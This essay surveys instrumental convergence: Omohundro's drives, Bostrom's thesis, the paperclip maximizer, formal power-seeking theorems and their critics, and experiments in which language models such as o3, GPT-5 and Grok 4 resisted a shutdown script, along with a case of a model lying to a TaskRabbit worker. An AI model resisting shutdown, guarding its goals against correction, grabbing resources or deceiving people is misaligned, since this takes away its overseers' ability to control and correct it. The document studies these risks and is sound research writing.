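# Instrumental convergence and whether an information-seeking AI would preserve humanity

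## Final goals, instrumental goals and convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable agents with very different ultimate aims will pursue many of the same intermediate aims. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to predict what a machine far more capable than people would do, even if nobody knew its ultimate aim. The prediction is usually grim, because the intermediate aims include staying in operation and gathering resources, and a powerful machine could do both at human expense. But the intermediate aims also include gaining knowledge, so some writers predict more hopefully that an AI that needs information would have a reason to preserve humanity, because people and their societies supply so much of it.

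The thesis depends on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach a final goal. For example, if a woman buys a plane ticket to Lisbon to see her sister, seeing her sister is the final goal, at least for this purpose, and getting the ticket is instrumental. If her sister came to visit her before the trip, she would no longer need the ticket.

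Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work about advanced AI, uses plane tickets to explain instrumental goals. Every passenger on an aircraft has a ticket because each of them wanted to be somewhere and saw that a ticket would get them there, not because passengers have a built-in urge to buy tickets. Likewise, an AI that protects itself or stockpiles energy need not have a self-protection module or any liking for energy. It only has to keep choosing whatever it expects to serve its final goal best.

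In this literature, words like "want" imply little about psychology. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) calls a system intelligent if it tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, whatever the goal is and however the system is built. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) similarly uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A superintelligence is an agent far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Most of the argument concerns this hypothetical agent, because a better reasoner is more likely to notice which steps would help it achieve its goal.

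### The paperclip maximizer

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the standard example, the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The goal is deliberately silly and doesn't include survival, power or knowledge, so if the machine's plans include them, they must have come from somewhere else.

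Suppose the operators plan to switch the machine off. The machine predicts that there will be more paperclips if it keeps working, so, without any fear of death, it ranks a plan that averts the shutdown above an otherwise equal plan that allows it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) makes explicit that this preference holds only if the machine predicts that its destruction would leave the universe with fewer paperclips. If the operators had a better paperclip maximizer ready to take over the factory, this one would have no reason to resist being scrapped.

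Now suppose the operators propose to leave the machine running but change its goal to making staples. The machine has to evaluate this proposal by its current goal, and by that goal a future full of staples is a poor one. So it has a reason to protect its goal from change, and that reason would be just as strong if the new goal were much nobler.

Better thinking pays for a different reason. A faster search through possible factory designs turns up better factories, and the machine bears the cost of the improvement once and collects the benefit for as long as it runs. Better technology pays in the same way, since it yields more paperclips from each tonne of steel. As for resources, paperclips consist of matter, and bending wire takes energy. Arbital uses 10<sup>55</sup> as an illustrative figure for the paperclips that an unopposed maximizer could produce by spreading as far as it can and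 converting all the matter it reaches. A more modest plan would have to beat that number before one should expect the machine to adopt it. (The machine would not tear down a working paperclip factory for scrap, at least until the factory had made all the paperclips it was going to make. Resources matter to it only as a means.)

Machines with other goals would take the same steps. A machine that maximizes diamonds also needs matter and energy, although a diamond may contain no iron. A machine whose only goal is to keep a button pressed would build a fortress around the button, then store energy to maintain the fortress, and could use the output of another star to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to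 build supercomputers for the search. A benevolent superintelligence would also have reason to acquire resources, since it could use them to support a larger flourishing civilization.

Some modest goals escape this pattern, but Bostrom points out that even an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips might never stop. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then keep checking its checks as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it valued. An agent escapes the pattern more reliably if its task has definite limits and its goal also penalizes large effects on the world, but its designers have to build in both features.

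### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Omohundro (2008) introduced the argument to the research literature in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would exhibit "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would model their own operation and improve themselves. They would make their goals explicit as a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number for how desirable it is, and would guard that function against modification. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources, and use them efficiently.

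Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot, chosen because it sounds harmless. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so a robot whose goal is to play chess has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. Omohundro (2016) later reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this argument and explain it to his friends, while red-faced members of his lecture audiences could not be persuaded.

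The chess robot alone doesn't sufficiently support Omohundro's claim about AI systems "of any design", so he also drew on economics. In the 2008 lecture he described somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will keep travelling in circles, spending money on every trip without ending up anywhere they like better. A theorem in microeconomics says that an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation only by acting as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro thought that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove such weaknesses, so very different machines would end up with the same rational design. Bostrom is more cautious about a closely related point. He argues that an agent loses little by holding a few inconsistent beliefs if it never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit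 them, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge like hunger. Many people need to file a tax return, whatever else they want from life, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He kept the idea and gave it the name and formulation that most later writers use. His list has five entries: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

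Bostrom claims that attaining any of several instrumental values would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realized for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range ...". He infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Both supporters and critics often remember the thesis as stronger than this. Because it concerns only what many agents are likely to do, a single imaginable agent that does not care about its own survival is not a counterexample, and the thesis alone cannot establish what a particular agent will do.

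The thesis's reference to situations matters as much as its reference to goals, because an instrumental goal lasts only as long as the circumstances that make it useful. Even goal-content integrity, which looks like the firmest entry on the list, has exceptions. If other agents can read a machine's goals, the machine may gain by changing them. For instance, it might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will dare to make deals with it. Bostrom also concedes that if a superintelligence suspects it has rivals of similar power, its reasons involve strategic complications that nobody fully understands. Where the thesis does support a prediction, we can predict what the agent will seek but not how it will seek it, much as someone playing a strong chess program can predict the result but not the moves.

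Arbital requires a convergent strategy to beat the alternatives for most goals, not just to help achieve them. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco would help a person get there, but few sensible travellers would do it if another seller offered the flight for $400. Arbital makes this requirement semi-formal by considering the goals that short computer programs can express. A class of strategies is convergent if, for at least 90% of those goals, the best plan the agent can find falls within the class. The entry acknowledges that the threshold is arbitrary. Still, the test explains why it is safer to call a very general strategy such as "acquire resources" convergent than a specific one such as "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes", which has many more competitors. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, among others, have since tried to replace such informal tests with theorems.

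### Knowledge on the lists

Knowledge appears on all of these lists, though seldom under its own heading. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, treats it as part of resource acquisition. He expects systems to acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors", and in the same passage he expects them to take other agents' resources by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. He treats information like any other useful thing that someone else may have, with trade as only one way to get it. Arbital has separate entries for learning about the world and for carrying out relevant scientific investigations.

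Bostrom places information under cognitive enhancement. Better information tends to improve decisions, so agents will tend to give instrumental value to many kinds of it. But an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Learning takes time and effort, and storing knowledge takes space. Information that will never affect any decision is worth nothing to an agent that does not value knowledge for its own sake. Bostrom illustrates these limits with the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

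Humans are a misleading guide to how an AI would seek knowledge, because natural selection made them want to find things out even when the knowledge is useless. A pure paperclip maximizer would instead work out how many additional paperclips a fact would help it make, and pursue or ignore it accordingly. Of all the goals on the lists, knowledge is therefore the one whose convergent form is easiest to confuse with its human form. Bostrom names scientific curiosity, along with benevolent concern for others, among the traits that one should not assume a superintelligence would have as final values.

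### From convergence to danger

He bases that warning on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as orthogonal axes on a graph, where a point can move along one without moving along the other. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

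Bostrom argues that an agent could be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever other faculty moral insight requires. He needs only this possibility to answer the common first reaction that a truly intelligent being would see that counting paperclips is a pointless way to spend eternity. He can accept that there are moral truths, and that a fully rational agent would recognize them and act on them. An agent without moral insight might not be fully rational in a philosopher's sense, but it would be just as effective.

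According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not by itself bring good aims. Instrumental convergence implies that even a machine with odd but innocent aims cannot be expected to leave people in peace. Bostrom notes in a footnote that human beings might constitute threats and "certainly constitute physical resources". Their bodies, farms and cities are made of matter that has other uses, and they can interfere by switching a machine off or altering its goals. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which supplements their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the first would have to share the universe with it or fight it. They regard this as the urgent concern for the machine, because it would have to act before people built the rival. Even an agent that is indifferent to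 people, rather than hostile, therefore has reason to displace or disarm them.

The argument needs more than the two theses. Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, and people may be unlikely to build some of them. Bostrom thinks that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build than one with humane values. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods give developers little control over the goals a system ends up with. These are further claims about engineering, and a reader could accept both theses and still reject either claim. The argument also assumes that the machine could prevail over humans, because a weaker one might do better by cooperating. Bostrom drew a still stronger conclusion in 2014, that catastrophe is the default outcome. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to examine whether convergence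 supports that conclusion.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares list several early dissenters. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems would be driven toward ethics. J. Storrs Hall had made a similar argument in 2007, based on the gains from trade. Frank Tipler thought that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent will trade only while trading gets it more than force would. This answer is much weaker against Waser and Hall if force would use up or risk a lot of the agent's resources, or destroy what the agent wants.

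Bostrom also accepts that people might arrange matters so that promoting human welfare was an agent's best way of pursuing its goal. He worries that the arrangement would last only while that remained true, and that a machine built to compute pi would turn on humanity as soon as it expected to get more digits by doing so. The hopeful writers mentioned at the start believe, in effect, that such an arrangement already exists without anyone having designed it, because a machine that seeks knowledge will find that people are a source of it. If convergence gives such a machine reasons to use people as matter and to treat them as a threat, does the same reasoning also give it a reason to protect them?

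## Theorems about instrumental convergence and the objections to them

Omohundro and Bostrom argued mostly from examples, such as the paperclip maximizer, which leaves open whether a differently built machine would act the same way. Several researchers have since tried to answer that question with theorems. These theorems describe what an idealized agent would do in a simplified world, so the dispute is now about the simplifications and whether one of them produces the result by itself.

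### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a set of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. Its options in a region depend on the resources it assigns there, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include matter and energy, but also techniques, such as one for turning ore into steel, that let the agent do things it couldn't do before.

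The agent scores the final state of each region and follows whichever complete plan gives the highest total. If it gives every possible state of a region the same score, it is indifferent to that region. One might hope that the agent would leave people in such a region alone, since it has no preference about what happens there.

Whether it does so depends on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a course of action that returns more resources than it uses. Solar panels, for instance, take energy to make but later produce more than that. Suppose a cheap lunch in the human region would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores higher than any plan possible without resources from the human region. Then every optimal plan extracts something from the human region. The agent is indifferent to what happens in that region, so all plans score the same there. Elsewhere, a plan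 that extracts nothing can do no better than the best plan without the extra resources, so it scores lower than the plan that uses the cheap lunch.

The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's total by at most 5 points, and using the resources elsewhere would add more than 5 points, the agent still extracts them.

The theorem establishes only that the agent gains new resources from at least one action in the region. It does not establish that the agent takes everything there or that the inhabitants come to harm. If the most useful thing in the region were something the inhabitants produced, collecting it would also satisfy the theorem.

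Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a toy example, the Bit Universe, to show how an agent might take nearly everything. Each region is a row of *m* cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it gives some regions more weight than others.

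If the human region has a weight of zero and the other regions start with at least *m* 0s between them, every optimal plan burns all the cells in the human region except perhaps one. If two were left at the end and there was still a 0 elsewhere, the agent could have burned one of them and used the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If the human region has a positive weight, the agent turns its cells into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, inhabitants who cared about a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it.

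This is also the reply to Tipler's argument from the abundance of resources. Even with more energy available elsewhere, the agent would spare the Earth only if it found that stripping it would use more resources than it yielded, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider implausible. Each square metre of land receives around 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre holds around 10<sup>8</sup> joules in plants and other biomass.

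They acknowledge the model's limits. Its agent is more or less omniscient, since it can identify the best of all possible plans. The agent also stands outside the universe on which it acts, so the model can represent the agent's destruction or improvement only through awkward additions. The model can include other agents of similar power only if the agent can already predict how they will respond. One can add that the agent scores only the final state, so delay itself does not lower the score.

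### Counting goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from a given utility function. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead ask how many possible goals favour a given action. They use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Such a process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function represents the goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

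Imagine an agent at a fork. If it goes left, it stays in end state A forever. If it goes right, it can continue to any of three other end states, B, C or D. The agent is patient, so only the reward in its end state matters. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution. Ties are then unlikely enough to ignore.

Each end state then has a 1/4 probability of having the highest reward. The agent goes left only if A has the highest reward, so going right is best with probability 3/4. With 99 end states beyond the junction, the probability would be 99/100. The agent goes right because the end state with the highest reward is probably there, not because the example rewards it for having choices.

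Turner and colleagues take any reward function and count the ways of reassigning its numbers to the states, so they do not need to assume independent draws. Suppose the rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 0, with the 10 at A. Swapping A's reward with that of any other end state changes the best move.

| Assignment | A | B | C | D | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Left |
| Exchange A and B | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 | Right |
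| Exchange A and C | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| Exchange A and D | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 | Right |

There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers, and left is best in 6 of them. In general, if the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, at least as many assignments favour the larger side as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues prove a version of this that holds no matter how patient the agent is, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. A second version applies to many more environments, but only for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future.

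Shutdown is a special case because, in these models, an agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, like the agent at A. If the agent could otherwise reach several lasting states, most assignments of reward favour going to one of those over being shut down. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost kills the player, the game ends in a single game-over state, but if the player survives, thousands of lasting outcomes can still be reached. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

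The word "power" in their title has a technical meaning. The POWER of a state is roughly the reward that an agent starting there can expect to obtain, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can expect from state s onward if its reward function is R, and γ is the weight it gives each step's reward relative to the previous step's. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, which the agent can't control. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent with γ close to 1 has a POWER of 1/2 at A, the average of a single draw, and 3/4 at the junction, the average of the best of three draws.

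The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, an agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with 2/3, and the state with less POWER is the better choice for two thirds of random reward functions. The other state is a detour for most goals, and its high average value comes from the remaining third.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the results. The theorems cover only finite worlds in which the agent always sees what state it is in, and only exactly optimal policies. "Most" means a majority of reassignments, each counted equally. But AI developers try to specify good reward functions, so most reassignments could favour avoiding shutdown while the few reward functions developers would actually choose did not. Turner and colleagues reply that reward functions without bad incentives may be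 hard to specify. That is plausible, but it is a claim about engineering that a counting argument can't establish.

### Agents that do not maximize

Real systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement of optimality. They ask only whether a decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings can be a reward function or any other input that guides the choice.

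Suppose that every setting that sends the agent left at the fork can be rearranged in three ways that send the agent right, and that no two rearrangements produce the same setting. Then at least three times as many settings lead right as left. The theorem holds in the same form for any number of rearrangements, so it replaces "at least half" with "at least" a specific fraction, which in this example is again 3/4.

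The agent doesn't have to be a maximizer, or even sensible. One procedure in the paper reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1, so it survives under five of its six settings. A more realistic procedure tries several actions, estimates how much reward each one brings, and then sticks with the best. Turner and Tadepalli show that this procedure is also retargetable. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that picks death whatever its settings, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

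Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps, to connect retargetability with ability. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most goals about which screen the agent sees after 1,000 steps require it to leave the room. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to find the way out, so rewarding it for something outside can't get it to leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better, so changing the reward can redirect it. They speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and that sufficiently capable agents will therefore tend to seek power in the real world. Experiments can address more directly how today's models behave.

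The game also shows that the result depends on whether goals concern actions or outcomes. The player begins with five possible actions. Suppose that all of them are fatal except climbing down the ladder. Most settings that reward the actions themselves favour a fatal one, because four of the five are fatal, but most settings that reward outcomes further ahead favour the ladder, because a living player can reach more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that care only about actions less worrying, though also less useful. They also make exceptions for agents whose goals agree with human interests and for agents that nobody can retarget.

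### Random desires

The most detailed objection keeps the method of counting goals but changes what is counted. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes, for the sake of argument, that her desires are a random sample from all possible desires. A desire is a function that scores every "world", or complete way things might turn out, by how well it satisfies her. Gallow assumes that all worlds have the same expected score, that each score is equally likely to be a given amount above or below the average, and that knowing one world's score does not help predict another's.

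Under these assumptions, if Sia compares just two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if the options are stealing a power station and leaving it alone. The probabilities differ only when she has at least three options or when one choice leads to others, and Gallow finds three such differences.

Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance. An option's expected value is the probability-weighted average score of the worlds it might bring about. An average over many worlds is usually near the middle, while a single world's score can be far above or below it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the spread of an option's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for an option with a certain result and about 0.58 for one with three equally likely results. The more certain option will therefore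 be the best more often, and also the worst more often. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, Sia's probabilities of choosing each of three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow sees no reason why this bias should favour the items on Bostrom's list. Sia can't foresee what she would choose if she became more intelligent, so cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance. Her survival may also leave more to chance if she is a disruptive presence in the world.

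Sia is also biased toward keeping her present desires, which is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms. Suppose that Sia will later choose between two prizes, and that changing her desires would make her choose the first. If she keeps her desires, she can have whichever prize she now prefers, but if she changes them, she will get the first. This is the fork again, with two end states on one side and one on the other. If all the scores come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Gallow warns that other decisions could favour changing them.

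Finally, Sia tends to prefer choices that lead to more choices. Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues on this, but he denies that it amounts to a bias toward survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with playing, so, other things being equal, a Sia who picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play.

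In the example, the safe option closes off all later decisions, which shows that an agent can survive without having further choices. The example is quite artificial, because staying alive usually leaves an agent with more decisions than dying does. The theorem about shutdown assumes this usual case, and Gallow has shown that one must check the assumption for each decision.

His objection to the step from "more likely" to "likely" is harder to answer. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either. He also distinguishes having something from pursuing it. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt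 takes time and usually fails. If Sia wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay the delivery. Such a delay doesn't matter in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, because the agent's utility depends only on the final state.

Gallow argues that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who replies that acquiring resources would have only slight downsides for a superintelligence has already assumed something about its desires.

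His deepest disagreement with the earlier theorems is over whether a goal can be about the choice itself as well as its outcome. He points out that Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and Turner and colleagues, assume that different choices can lead to the same outcome, whereas each of his possible worlds includes the choice that led to it. A machine that calculates digits of pi might prefer a world in which it never interrupts its calculations to one in which it stops to repurpose human beings as hardware, even if stopping would eventually yield more digits. When worlds include choices, any option is the best one for infinitely many desires. If Sia has *n* options, the probability that she chooses any given one is at least 1/2<sup>n−1</sup>, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four.

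But this way of sampling also almost never produces the goals that worry Bostrom. A paperclip maximizer gives the same score to two worlds that each contain a million paperclips and differ only in whether Sia bought the steel or stole it. Gallow's sample scores the two worlds independently, so the scores almost never match. Arbital's test for convergence uses goals that short computer programs can express, and many of these would treat the two worlds alike. Neither sample describes the goals that training produces. Gallow says that an AI trained for a task may well be more likely to want to perform that task than to want something random, and he calls for empirical research on the desires of future systems. His argument seriously weakens the inference from convergence alone to catastrophe, but it does not refute the theorems about goals that concern only outcomes.

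### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Gallow accepts goal preservation in many cases, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the usual argument for it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because abandoning a goal does not mean failing to pursue a goal the agent has. Before the change, the agent still has the goal and can pursue it. Afterwards, it no longer has that goal, so it cannot be neglecting it. They call this the timing problem.

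A familiar position in the philosophy of practical reason makes the idea easier to accept. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way defends the view that people who intend an end must either intend the necessary means or give up the end. On this view, the woman who planned to visit her sister in Lisbon meets the requirement whether she buys a ticket or decides not to go. Deciding not to go may be unkind to her sister, but it is not a failure of means-end rationality.

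A defender of convergence can reply that the machines in the theorems do more than satisfy this requirement. They compare predicted futures and choose the one that ranks highest by their present goal, so the paperclip maximizer would refuse to become a staple maximizer. The timing problem therefore counts against the claim that rationality as such requires stable goals, but much less against a prediction about machines built to maximize in this way. Advanced AI systems may or may not be built like this.

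Sharadin raises a related challenge to Bostrom in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Arguments for convergence assume that certain means promote a wide range of goals, so they need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Bostrom writes of increasing the chances that a goal is realized, but one can ask what the increase is relative to. A bigger factory raises the expected number of paperclips compared with doing nothing, but may lower it compared with a better use of the same steel. The formal models avoid this problem by comparing whole plans or policies, but they must then specify all the alternatives in advance.

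### What the theorems imply about people

Under the theorems' assumptions, an agent tends to do better by keeping its own options open. POWER measures what an agent could achieve from its present position, and its formula contains no term for anyone else's welfare. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others.

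The same results can favour leaving things intact. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that moves through a room containing a vase. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase at once, because the robot couldn't put it back together and would have fewer options. Humanity might be worth keeping for the same reason, because an agent could not undo its destruction. But the theorem gives the robot a reason to spare the vase only for now, and that reason may disappear once a broken vase opens up more options than a whole one. Gallow raises the possibility that a future with people in it would contain more choices for Sia than an empty one, because other deliberating agents tend to force decisions. That would be a reason to keep people around, but not to treat them kindly. As Arbital notes, claims about instrumental convergence are not ethical claims, and whether a strategy is good for people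 needs a separate argument.

The theorems provide even less guidance about an agent that needs information. The agents in the main results of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and of Turner and colleagues already know how their worlds work, so they would gain nothing by studying those worlds. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a version of their model for agents with limited abilities might reveal new convergent goals, including computing power and logical truths that are hard to compute.

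In an appendix, Turner and colleagues take a small step in this direction by considering an agent that must learn what its actions do. At first it acts at random and gets, on average, the value of a single random draw. Once it has learned how to reach three of the five end states, it can expect the best of three draws, and once it can reach all five, the best of five. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its POWER rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and then to 5/6. Knowledge therefore increases POWER by enabling the agent to use options that already existed. The increase doesn't depend on how the agent got the knowledge or what has since happened to its source.

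## Signs of instrumental goals in present AI systems

Unlike the agents in the theorems, a language model has to find out what its surroundings contain, and it gets most of its goals from a prompt. This makes instrumental goals hard to detect. A model that avoids being shut down may have inferred that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, which would make survival an instrumental goal. But it may instead be following a prompt that steered it toward this behavior, or copying one of the many stories in its training data about machines that resist being shut down.

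### Shutdown tests

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and had them run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned the models that the next request would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

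This is what Omohundro's chess robot example would suggest, since the researchers had given the models a task and no reason to value the shutdown. The results changed with the instructions. When the user prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, but it fell to 2% when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others.

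A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were still unclear. A model told to solve some problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from solving them must guess which the user cares about more. The team told three models that accepting shutdown came first and that the way to accept it was to request the next problem. None of the models then resisted, even when the team told them that they were about to be wiped to make room for a more capable system.

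A participant in a one-week project organized by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated the comparison in December 2025 with OpenAI's o4-mini. Palisade's wording already asked the model to allow the shutdown, but o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 runs in Palisade's own test. It never did so with wording based on DeepMind's, but 100 runs are too few to rule out a low rate. A model that resisted 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 100 runs.

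DeepMind's result is strong evidence against the idea that these models have a standing desire to survive, but much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which doesn't require such a desire. The thesis predicts that a model will resist shutdown while resisting helps it finish the maths, and will stop resisting once the maths is done. In another DeepMind test, the shutdown came after the models had submitted their answers, and they complied every time.

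Clearer instructions work because they change what the model is trying to do. If the most important part of the assignment is to allow the shutdown, resisting no longer helps the model complete it. Bostrom's argument is about an agent that keeps its goal when people try to correct it, and neither group gave its models such a goal.

Thorstad adds that nothing important was at stake in Palisade's test, that one study of one task can't support a broad conclusion, and that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. The last point is fair only for the runs with added instructions, because without them the three most capable models all resisted nearly every time.

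Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they knew other models were present. One proposed explanation is that the models imitate human writing, in which people protect relatives and even strangers. A model that protects another without any benefit to its own task is not pursuing an instrumental goal. If imitation can make a model protect others, it might also explain some cases in which a model protects itself.

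### How far a prompt can move the results

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, consists of 76 hand-written scenarios that give a model the opportunity to avoid shutdown, copy itself, escape monitoring, gain unauthorized access, or deceive somebody. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used it to measure how much a short prompt suffix could change a model's responses. One suffix told the model to prioritize completing its objective without interruption and to preserve its ability to act. The other required transparency and forbade deception, resistance to shutdown, and self-copying. Another language model judged whether each response proposed or endorsed an instrumental strategy.

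Hoscilowicz tested six versions of Qwen3, a family of openly available models from Alibaba, with either 4 billion or 30 billion parameters. "Base" models were not trained to follow instructions, "Instruct" models were, and "Thinking" models were further trained in long reasoning. Each percentage is the share of usable responses that the judge classed as instrumental.

| Qwen3 version | Suffix encouraging instrumental steps | Suffix forbidding them |
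|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% |

The suffixes had the largest effect on instruction-trained models. Among these, the larger models gave slightly fewer instrumental responses under the forbidding suffix, the opposite of what one would expect if more capable models were harder to control. But the gap between 4.23% and 2.82% is about one response, and Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few percentage points.

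The high figures are weak evidence of instrumental goals, because the encouraging suffix was more or less a request for such steps. Hoscilowicz compared only the two suffixes, so the table doesn't show how often a model would choose these steps if the prompt didn't mention them. The low figures are more informative because they show that a sentence or two can suppress the behaviour in models of this size, at least when the models are answering questions about imaginary situations, although anyone who can write the prompt can bring it back just as easily.

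### Apes, actors and desserts

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute say they think much of this field has repeated a mistake from the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers tried to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", it looked as if she had invented a compound word. Excitement about such results faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee's sessions in full and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

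Prompting is an even greater problem with language models, since they produce nothing until somebody gives them an input. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test that keeps out bots, then lied to the worker about why it needed help. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and also did the browsing, because the model couldn't.

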